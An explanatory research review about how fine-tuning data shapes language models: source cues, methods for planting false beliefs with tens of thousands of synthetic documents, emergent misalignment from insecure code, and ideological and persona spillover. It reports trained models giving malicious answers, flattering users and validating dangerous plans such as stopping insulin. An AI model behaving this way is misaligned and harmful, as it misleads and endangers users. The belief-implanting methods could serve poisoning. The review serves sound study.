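The newspaper version beat the social-media version in 60.7% of cases. Much of the preference came from birth dates, and there was hardly any for employers. The results also varied by model. On Pythia-6.9B, the newspaper style won 77.3% of the time, but correct spelling won only 53.3%. Two Chinese models, tested in Chinese, favoured newspapers in 57% and 60% of cases. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

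The plain test statements might have favoured newspaper prose by resembling it. Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel, and the model still preferred the newspaper's version of a fact to the novel's 64.8% of the time. Another explanation, that formal text is just easier to learn from, is harder to rule out. In a separate experiment without conflicting claims, the model learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles than from the others. The scores would look much the same whether the model preferred these styles because their sentences were clearer or because it trusted them more.

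#### Agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues think the preference comes from agreement between documents. During pretraining, a model could learn that claims in newspaper style tend to match other documents, while claims in novels often don't, and then give more weight to new claims in the style that matches more often. They call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis.

The experiment used two groups of invented newspapers, so no model had seen the sources before. Each invented person had two conflicting biographies, one beginning "According to" and a newspaper from group A, the other citing a newspaper from group B. For some people, further biographies that named no source supported one version or the other, which provided evidence about which newspapers were reliable. For the rest, the model saw only the two conflicting biographies.

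When the extra biographies backed the two groups equally, the model had no preference about the remaining people. As the balance tipped towards group A, it increasingly favoured group A's version of people for whom it had no evidence. This result is harder to attribute to readability, since the biographies differed only in the name of the newspaper. The model also learned a subtler cue in a version where every biography cited the same newspaper, Global News, but one group had volume numbers below 1,000 and the other above. When one side had nine supporting texts to the other's one, the preference levelled off only after about ten passes through the data.

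The same method could undo a preference the model had learned in pretraining. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that supported newspaper-style and novel-style claims equally, its preference for newspaper-style claims disappeared. When the data favored novel-style claims nine to one, the preference reversed.

As in the persona experiments, the majority can be wrong. If forums supply most of the text about tax brackets, posts in forum style will agree with most other text on the subject, and a model could learn to prefer them to the commentator's. It could learn to prefer hers if forum users contradict each other and her posts match the textbooks, the tax office and the newspapers. Li and colleagues used only synthetic biographies and didn't repeat the experiment during pretraining, so the size of either effect in a real corpus is unknown.

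### Forty thousand documents and a warning label

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead studied how firmly a model can come to hold a planted falsehood. In their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, they first write several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model then writes about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters, and revises each once. The researchers mix these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on the mixture.

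The researchers count the model as believing a false claim if it answers as if the claim were true, both when asked directly and in tasks where the claim matters only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. Their 24 false claims fall into four groups: claims about events after the model's training data ends, conceivable but false reports of earlier events (such as a golfer turning down a contract), "subtle" technical falsehoods that sound plausible, and "egregious" claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. The method worked well on most claims and least well on the egregious ones. Models often defended the planted claim in a debate, and instructions to reason from first principles barely reduced their belief.

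#### Credible names made no difference

Krasheninnikov's results suggested that models should learn more from documents that look reliable, so Slocum and colleagues had Claude edit their finished documents in four ways. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, another used believable fictional names, and a third removed names and affiliations. Models trained on these three versions believed the documents' claims about equally.

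The fourth edit replaced technical language with everyday wording, which lowered belief on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model had to compare full accounts of the true and false worlds, which are highly technical. This drop fits the preference for formal style, but these edits changed more of the text than swapping names did and often left it blander. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. Realism hardly mattered, and the original Llama model still learned from many documents that it rated as obviously machine-written.

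#### Notices of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were untrue, and another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily spotted the notice and recognised that the document was false.

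*Epistemic Goggles* (2026) compares fine-tuning on documents that assert a planted claim with fine-tuning on versions that include text denying it. Both models started out neutral and moved towards believing the claim as they trained on more documents, and the denials did little to slow this. The paper's remedy is a separately trained module that edits the gradients during training so that the model treats the planted content as fiction.

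#### An instruction to pretend

One of Slocum's conditions did prevent belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and opened each conversation with a system prompt (the developer's instructions to an assistant) in which they set out the false claims, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer held the claims. A notice of falsehood in the same conversational format reduced belief only in egregious claims, as it had in documents.

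Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training changes how it plays that role without changing its ordinary answers. This resembles the persona hypothesis, though they didn't test it directly. Putting the instruction at the top of plain documents stopped the model from believing egregious claims and lowered some scores on the others, but only the conversational version worked consistently. Forum threads are plain documents, so a developer couldn't simply add a line telling the model to pretend.

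### Judging sources while reading

A model could also fail to discount a source because it is bad at judging sources in general. Researchers can check this without training by putting the source and its claim in the prompt.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in Haiti in 1984. After a model answered, they told it what figure a named news site gave and asked for its answer again. The figure was either the true answer or the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. The 132 news sites ranged from obscure to very popular, and half of them scored high on a measure that combines several published reliability ratings. The study included about 670,000 trials.

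If models took reliability into account, they would change more when a more reliable site made the claim. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Averaging over such different questions can hide a pattern, so the researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same figure. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51% or 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A site's popularity correlated with the size of the change about twice as strongly as its reliability did, but that correlation was still only 0.07.

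Larger and newer models were better at moving towards the truth and at keeping correct answers, but no better at weighing sources. GPT-5 was the best at the first two, and kept its correct answers 92% of the time when a site contradicted them. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5 and may weigh sources better, although scale had not helped with this in earlier models.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also told the models to rate each site before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models had some knowledge of the sites. The changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the published scores. The 0.46 correlation may overstate how much the models relied on their view of the site. They apparently had the claim in context when they rated it, and an implausible figure could have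 lowered both the rating and the change in the answer.

#### Three reading tasks

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between knowing and acting in *The SMeL Test*. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica down to the anonymous forum 4chan, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one task, only a document from a bad source contained an answer, so the model should have said it didn't know. In another, a good and a bad source gave different answers. The last task asked for a factual summary of a subject, with each source providing a separate fact. The table gives the error rates with 4chan as the bad source and Britannica as the good one.

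| Model | Answered from 4chan alone (%) | Wrong when Britannica contradicted 4chan (%) | Used 4chan's fact in a summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

When 4chan was the only source, OpenAI's o3 repeated its claim almost every time. When Britannica gave a different figure, o3 was wrong in 1.3% of cases. Reddit had more influence than 4chan. When it conflicted with Britannica, it misled Llama in 40.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.7%, and o3 used Reddit's fact in 60.8% of its summaries.

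All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes noted in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction wasn't a factual source but still used a detail from it. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. Error rates rose when the sources were pairs of real news articles with an invented detail added, which are closer in style. Gemini's rate went from 9% to 24%, partly because it often declined to choose. In one such case, it explained that Reuters was the more trustworthy source but still answered that it didn't know.

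#### Kinds of source and stated track records

Models do better with broad categories of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing and attributed each table to an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, over named individuals and social-media users. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, which is discouraging when forums repeat an error such as the bracket myth.

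*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose, and that an apparently credible source moved them far more than the user's own opinion. However, models don't discount the least accurate sources enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on exam questions with four options, showing them the answer chosen by a predictor and the predictor's stated accuracy. A model should ignore a predictor that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and should rule out the answer of one that is never right. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

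### Why the results disagree

#### The number of documents

Krasheninnikov and Li gave their models very few texts about each claim, whereas Slocum used tens of thousands. Enough repetition could outweigh any discount. Suppose a model starts with odds of one to a million on a false claim. Each document from a good source multiplies the odds by 1.002, and each one from a poor source by 1.001. After 10,000 documents, the claim has a probability of 99.8% if the sources are good and 2.1% if they are poor. After 40,000 documents, the probability is nearly 100% either way.

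Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. However, they edited the credibility of the full set, so they could have missed a difference that exists with fewer documents. Varying credibility and quantity together would test this, but their paper doesn't include that experiment. For notices of falsehood, *Epistemic Goggles* provides evidence against the explanation that repetition overwhelms the denials. If it did, the denials should have noticeably slowed the initial rise in belief, but they hardly did.

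#### A competing claim

Li's models always had a competing version of each biography. In Slocum's experiments, none of the planted documents argued for the truth, so only the model's prior knowledge contradicted the false claims. That would explain why notices worked only on egregious claims, which pretraining contradicts most strongly. The reading tests fit this explanation. In the SMeL Test, o3 was far better at rejecting 4chan when Britannica contradicted it than when the Britannica text was about something else.

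This can't be the whole explanation, because the tags still made a difference in the second stage of Krasheninnikov's experiment, where no document competed with the new definitions. Where the explanation does apply, it is mildly good news for the developer, whose corpus contains both the bracket myth and the commentator's rebuttals. Training on the forums alone would do less to make a model track where the myth came from.

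#### What the cue had predicted before

Krasheninnikov's tags and Li's invented newspapers had no meaning until training connected them with claims that other documents supported or contradicted. A tag that predicted nothing had no effect. Slocum's notices were in plain English, but the model's training data contained few examples of such notices marking documents that later turned out to be wrong. Famous institutions do appear in pretraining data, but their names may not help separate true claims from false ones, since people attach them to both.

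In a small experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The statement "xyz is not Curie" gives a reader no reason to think xyz is Curie. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when the question asked for a name, but not when it asked about the person's life. A model's ability to interpret a label evidently isn't enough to make it learn differently from the text beside it.

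*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever appears inside a special tag in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, models from three families accepted between 74% and 100% of false claims from sources that the training hadn't used. The models read these claims in the prompt rather than learning them in training, so the result shows only that training can teach models a general rule about a tag.

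Of the three explanations, a cue's history fits the fine-tuning results best, though it doesn't explain why the new tag beat the reliable one. If this explanation is right, writing "unreliable" above every forum thread would have little effect until the model had been trained on many examples of that label beside claims that the rest of the corpus contradicts. Forums supply most of the text on the bracket question, so the rest of the corpus would often agree with the labeled threads.

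## Fine-tuning experiments on what else a model learns from chosen texts

Even if the developer drops the forums, a model can absorb unwanted traits from the commentator's own posts. To study how far such traits spread, several groups have fine-tuned models on narrow, carefully chosen texts and then asked them about something else.

### From insecure code to old bird names

In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of them expressed pleasure in human suffering. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class.

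*Nature* published the paper, and the *Peer Review File* shows that the referees disagreed about what it meant. One thought fine-tuning had in effect inferred the motive behind the insecure code and strengthened it. Another suspected that the requests for insecure code had given the model a harmless context. This referee also pointed out that models other than GPT-4o misbehaved on at most about 3% of the preregistered questions, and that nobody would train a commercial model on insecure code.

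Harmless data can have similar effects. In late 2025 the same group trained the model that learned archaic bird names and then counted 38 states. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), the model acted as though it came from the 19th century in general. The group also trained a model on innocent facts about Hitler's life, none of which identified him on its own. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts. The model identified itself as Hitler in 71% of its answers about who it was after two passes through the data, and in 99% after five.

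Berczi and colleagues produced the same persona without training by putting the facts in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B started identifying as Hitler after about six of them. But 90 old bird names in a prompt had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting works only when the examples point to a persona the model already knows well, which fine-tuning evidently doesn't require.

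Models can also generalize from training data that doesn't suggest a particular person or period. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained several models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the models became misaligned. Further tests suggested that the unpopularity of the preferences was the cause.

### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data much closer to the commentator's posts. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning school of thought, from a left-leaning one, and as a balanced textbook would. On the best tax base, for example, Claude wrote in the right-leaning answer that taxes on capital discourage investment, and in the left-leaning answer that capital income is concentrated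 at the top and that preferential rates for capital gains should end. All the answers are in dry academic prose and never mention parties or politicians. The researchers checked that each was factually defensible, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set separately and asked the resulting models about other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday plans. The original GPT-4.1 rated every answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a prompt p, along an ideological dimension k, is

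Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ is the average rating over repeated answers. Graham and colleagues then average the shifts within each category of prompts. Generalisation breadth is the range of categories in which this average differs significantly from zero.

The right-leaning set moved most categories to the right and the left-leaning set moved them to the left, by about 0.2 on average across ten ideological topics. Everyday subjects such as food also shifted, but less. Control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. Judges from three other model families gave almost the same ratings. In a test based on Pew opinion surveys, which used no judge, the original model's answers were slightly closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. Right-leaning training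 nearly erased this gap, and left-leaning training widened it by about half.

Leading questions got more extreme answers. On 85 prompts designed to elicit hard-right views, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after right-leaning training. On a matching set of hard-left prompts, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 after left-leaning training. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model argued that a meaningful redistribution of power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

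#### The balanced answers

The balanced answers were meant as a control, but they also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire of 62 propositions, and negative scores on its economic axis are left-wing. The original model scored −8.4 on that axis. Fine-tuning on the right-leaning set raised its score to −4.0, and fine-tuning on the balanced set raised it to −3.5. The two sets also produced the same extremity score on the hard-right prompts. Graham and colleagues think that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications for a model that starts out on the left.

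Comparing the right-leaning model with the original therefore overstates the effect of the slant. The problem is worse on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, where the balanced answers caused a shift of −0.06 and the right-leaning ones only −0.04. The left-leaning set is better evidence that a slant spreads, since it moved both models in the opposite direction from the balanced set. These results suggest to developers that training a model on even a strictly neutral commentator's writing could change its politics.

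#### Prompting compared with training

To find out how much of the shift came from training itself, the researchers also put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt and told it to use the same style and values on all topics. Generalisation amplification is the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the shift this prompt produces.

On new economics questions, the gap between prompting and training was small. The right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21 in the prompt and −0.26 in training, and the left-leaning ones +0.17 and +0.24. On the ten unrelated topics, the left-leaning prompt still produced roughly three quarters of the effect of training, but the right-leaning prompt had almost no effect on average. A developer can therefore use a prompt as a quick preview of where training will push a model, but a topic that doesn't change in the preview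 may still change in training. Amplification also compares five examples in the prompt with 200 in training, so the number of examples may explain some of the gap.

#### Diluted and more realistic data

When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of generic ones on programming and everyday tasks, the left-leaning shift fell by half, to 0.10, but remained significant on all ten topics. The right-leaning shift fell to 0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and on science. The researchers attribute the difference to the original model's leftward lean, which the right-leaning data had to counteract.

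The experiments also included data that a company might use. Training on sixty-two slanted answers to practical business questions had about three quarters of the effect of training on the academic sets. Training on fifty answers written in the voice of a human-resources consultant and emphasizing structural inequality moved the model left almost as far as left-leaning economics had.

Claude had written all these answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with questions and answers copied from think-tank websites. Material from conservative and libertarian institutes moved the model by −0.07, and material from progressive ones by +0.11. These texts most resemble the commentator's posts, because people wrote them to explain policy to the public. But they are openly political, and some cover the topics used in the test, so the results are weaker evidence that a slant spreads to new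 subjects.

### Accurate answers in a pseudoscientific tone

Graham and colleagues used the same method to separate what a text claims from how it sounds. They had Claude write three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety. The first set was accurate and scientific. The second was also accurate but read like a polished wellness magazine, with frequent mentions of clean and contaminated food. The third had a similar voice but made false claims, such as that people can trust their senses over a thermometer.

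After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on each set, the researchers gave it 40 messages in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy. A judge scored the replies from 0 (fully validating the user) to 1 (fully pushing back).

| Training answers | Pushback score |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 |
| Accurate, scientific tone | 0.82 |
| Accurate, wellness tone | 0.58 |
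| False, wellness tone | 0.10 |

One user had stopped taking insulin because they believed that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes. The model trained on false answers replied that the pancreas "remembers its true ancient function" once the body's energy pathways are clear. The model trained on accurate wellness answers gave less reckless replies, but it often offered sympathy when it should have corrected the user. When a user blamed a new 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, it replied that wanting to take "decisive action" was completely understandable, whereas the original model had firmly corrected the same user.

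The drop to 0.58 matters most to the developer, because checking the training answers for errors wouldn't have prevented it. Tone may not explain the whole drop, because in the example that Graham and colleagues print, the scientific answer warns that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator and the wellness answer doesn't. The right-leaning business answers also lowered the score, to 0.51, but most of the other political sets left it close to the original or raised it.

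The score of 0.10 is hard to interpret because training on false answers also damaged the model in other ways. It did 16 percentage points worse on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The model trained on accurate wellness answers kept its mathematical ability.

Another set contained advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim, but the answers emphasised whatever favoured the product and ended by urging the user to buy it. Training on 50 of these answers lowered the pushback score to 0.59, so learning from a one-sided selection of true statements can make a model less willing to correct people.

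### Style and opinion

Even if the developer deleted every political remark from the commentator's posts, her style would remain. One informal experiment tested whether a model can pick up opinions from style alone. The experimenter had GPT-4o mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. An automated check rated nearly all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and of the rest, more leaned left than right. GPT-4.1 still became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test after training on them. The effect persisted but was smaller when half of the training text was Wallace's original prose.

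The result has other possible explanations. Along with the style, GPT-4o mini may have added attitudes, such as contempt for opponents, that a check for left-wing or right-wing views would miss. Traits can also pass between related models through text that seems unconnected with those traits, and OpenAI made both models. A rewrite by an unrelated model would help rule this out. Trump's style is also unusually recognisable, so training on it may have led the model to draw on what it had already learned about his opinions. That could happen with a famous commentator but is unlikely with an obscure one.

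Less distinctive writing also reveals its author's politics. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* cites research that found more nouns in conservative language, and other work that inferred people's ideology from their non-political social-media posts. A model could learn these associations in pretraining.

Training on expressions of taste can shift a model's politics even more. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music that preferred country to hip-hop and mentioned no parties or policies. Its economic score on the Political Compass Test moved right from −8.4 to +3.4, a much larger shift than training on right-leaning economics had produced. It also moved from the libertarian to the authoritarian half of the social axis. But some of the answers did express values, such as one that recommended songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" for children.

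The style of the answers also matters. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot style, the shifts across topics became weaker, although the right-leaning set then had a larger effect on the Political Compass Test.

Cultural associations don't always have the expected effect. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using about a hundred answers for each. The two models then gave similar answers on political questions, and both differed from the original, although the Southern model should have become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. Both supported gun rights more strongly than the original did, but they also supported abortion. Terry suggests that the training may just have taught the models to state opinions, which the original usually declined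 to do. It may also have made them less coherent, as the coastal model responded with a sentence about anxiety and taco ingredients when asked to explain its views on abortion.

### How predictable the spillover is

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a developer generally can't stop training after a model has learned the intended behavior but before it shows that behavior in other domains. They fine-tuned five open models on answers that gave unsafe advice or flattered the user in one domain, such as medicine. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes, the amount of data and other settings, and measured how often each model showed the same trait in that domain and in others.

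The two rates had a regular relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of domains. For each of 14 pairs, results from all five models and all settings fell close to a single line, which accounted for about 90% or more of the variation.

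As an invented example, take α = −0.5 and β = 0.8:

| Unsafe answers in the trained domain (%) | Unsafe answers elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 31 |
| 90 | 70 |

Lowering the learning rate or stopping early moves a model up this table, so the trait spreads less because the model has learned it less. Weight decay, which discourages large changes to a model's parameters, also left the line much the same. Restricting training to certain layers of the network, one of several methods of limiting spillover, did change the slope for unsafe advice.

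The line differs between models. Among models trained on dangerous sports advice and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from those of the other models, the predictions were good for flattery but less good for unsafe advice. Flattery spread so easily that its rate was about the same in both domains.

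Both sides of the equation measure the same trait. If the developer wants the commentator's scepticism in answers about budgets, he should probably expect it in answers about medicine too. He can't use the equation to predict whether a model can learn her knowledge without her sarcasm, because that would require comparing two different traits within one domain. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't test political opinions.

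### Belief or performance

If a model trained on the commentator's posts is only imitating her, it should abandon her opinions when a user challenges them. Berczi and colleagues think the personas they produced by prompting were largely role-play, because the models often noticed that the examples described a person and worked out who it was. They have early evidence that fine-tuning has a deeper effect than prompting.

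In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared several kinds of training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model 15 historical personas, including Darwin, and wrote false statements that each persona would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through an invisible ether. A truth probe scored each statement on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

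They also tested behaviour. In one test, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
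| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Bad medical advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that starts from a written description of a character and also trains the model on its own reflections in that role. The last row uses different claims, on a range of harmful and neutral subjects. Its probe score is for the claims whose scores moved most, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them.

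The models trained on 300 answers played the persona well, giving the right identity 98% of the time, but they usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in the role. They defended true statements far more often than the persona's false ones. Training on bad medical advice had a deeper effect, even on claims unrelated to medicine. A difference remained when character training used the same number of examples.

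The probe may be measuring plausibility instead of belief, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Claims that scored higher were more likely to survive a challenge, but the correlation was only 0.21. The models also had a system prompt naming their character during the tests, which may have helped keep the role separate from their ordinary answers, as the instruction to pretend did for Slocum and colleagues. The developer wouldn't use such a prompt if he wanted the assistant to adopt the commentator's judgement. Training on much more text, with no role attached, can produce firm belief, as it did with Slocum's documents.

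#### Training against what a model knows

*Knowingly Wrong*, by Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), suggests that it is not safer for a model to repeat an error without believing it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was harmful in itself. On unrelated questions, the models trained on wrong mathematics answers gave misaligned responses 4% of the time at the mildest level and more than 60% at the most extreme.

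The less plausible the answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The trained model readily gave wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the right ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But absurd answers also differ from mild ones in other ways. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in the sea is probably lying or joking, and a model could learn that character from the answers.

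A second experiment kept the false claims the same but varied the instructions used to generate the answers. For 12 facts that the model already knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, the researchers created two sets of false answers. For one set, they told a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, they described a world in which the false claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so only the questions and answers remained.

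Both sets taught the model to assert the false claim, but the answers written under instructions to be wrong caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Across the facts in that set, excluding Pluto as an outlier, misalignment had a 0.96 correlation with how strongly a truth probe still favoured the true version. A simple classifier could also tell the two sets apart by their wording, so belief may not be the only cause. Two automated content filters flagged almost nothing in either set.

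This result may be compatible with Sturgeon's finding that emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true, despite the apparent conflict, because the two teams tested different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the fact they trained on, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested harmful claims that the training never mentioned. A model could continue to represent the truth about Brexit while its representation of other subjects shifts.

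On this evidence, training an assistant to repeat the bracket myth could do more general damage if the assistant already knows how brackets work. However, the experiment used answers in the assistant's own voice, whereas forum threads are other people's conversations. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't test training on plain documents.

### What might come with the commentator's expertise

The commentator's political leanings are the trait most likely to spread. In Graham and colleagues' experiments on her subject, fine-tuning on 200 careful answers was enough to change what a model wrote about criminal justice. If she favours lower taxes on capital, the developer should check the model's answers on the environment as well as on budgets. He should run the same check even if she has no discernible leaning, given the effect of the balanced answers. It is unclear whether the model would keep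 these opinions under pressure, since Graham and colleagues didn't challenge their models' political answers as Sturgeon and colleagues did.

The commentator's manner might spread too, but the evidence is less direct. The experiments with wellness and supplement answers suggest that a persuasive voice can make a model less willing to correct users, even when the facts are right. None of these experiments used sarcasm or overconfident forecasts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that their models' activations shifted towards overconfidence, but they had trained the models on wrong answers, whereas the commentator is usually right.

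Her older posts could cause a separate problem. If training on a few bird names can make a model answer as if it were the 19th century, training on posts from 15 years ago might lead it to treat old tax thresholds as current. This is a guess from one odd result, and dates on the posts may prevent the problem.

Most of these experiments trained models on questions and answers, so training on ordinary posts could have larger or smaller effects. The experiments also weren't designed to teach expertise. Graham and colleagues measured which way a model's economics answers leaned, but not whether the answers improved, so the developer can't tell how much unwanted change to expect for a given gain in knowledge.

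Her blind spots are the hardest to assess because none of these studies tested what happens to subjects a writer ignores, although the supplement answers show that one-sided emphasis can affect a model. Mathematics scores stayed within a percentage point of the original for every set except the false food-safety answers, so a model's existing knowledge of payroll would probably survive training on her posts, though it might still answer a payroll question as badly as she would.

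## Experiments that train on real social-media posts

Two groups have trained models on real posts from Facebook and Twitter (now X). One group tested whether the models learned a false claim, and the other tested whether they got worse at unrelated tasks. The posts contain no assistant responses, unlike the questions and answers in most of the fine-tuning experiments. Both groups used continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains further on plain documents by predicting the next token.

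### A false story about arson

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. The police had reported on 6 January 2020 that they had taken legal action against 183 people, which in some cases meant only a caution. They had charged 24 of those people over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on passages from these posts. The paper names two different models, but its appendix suggests they used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 tokens of training text. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with corrected versions of the posts, or with neutral text, in the same positions. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The training text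 for every copy also contained accurate passages about the wider police action, including the figure of 183, so a model could learn that number without the false posts.

They then gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson. Two annotators, who didn't know how each model had been trained, marked the answers that asserted arson arrests and agreed on every one. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers made the claim, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The three runs on false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, while no comparison run produced more than one. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers.

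Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of people arrested for arson as 183. Others gave it as 13, 18 or 133. A developer who searched the model's answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

Training on corrected posts mostly kept the model from making the arrest claim, but it didn't teach the model how many people were charged. The model got that number wrong in 18 of 36 answers, about as many as after training on the false posts, and often gave 14 instead of 24.

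#### The count and the wording

To find out which part of the posts led models to learn the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions.

| Number in the passages | Legal wording | Answers asserting arson arrests (%) | Answers giving 183 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
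| 24 | Charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3 | 0 |
| 183 | Charges | 0 | 41.7 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7 | 41.7 |

Models learned the story from the wording even when the number was right. Models trained on the arrest wording also never described anyone as charged, while those trained on the other wording did so in at least half of their answers. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, so the difference between 58.3% and 66.7% means little. But the wording had an effect in all three runs, and a similar effect on answers to the 12 earlier prompts.

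Tian and Rizoiu write that the misleading story outlives the number, meaning that a model can forget or garble a figure and still retain the false account of what happened. They compare this to human memory, since people tend to remember the gist of a text longer than its exact figures. For example, if forum users keep repeating that a raise cost somebody £900 a year, an assistant trained on their posts might give a different sum, or none, and still warn people against taking a raise.

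#### Decisions based on the number

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, once about a quarter of the way through training and again at the end. They used a fixed rule to check whether the number in each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The correct number, 24, is below both thresholds, while the incorrect numbers 133 and 183 are above both.

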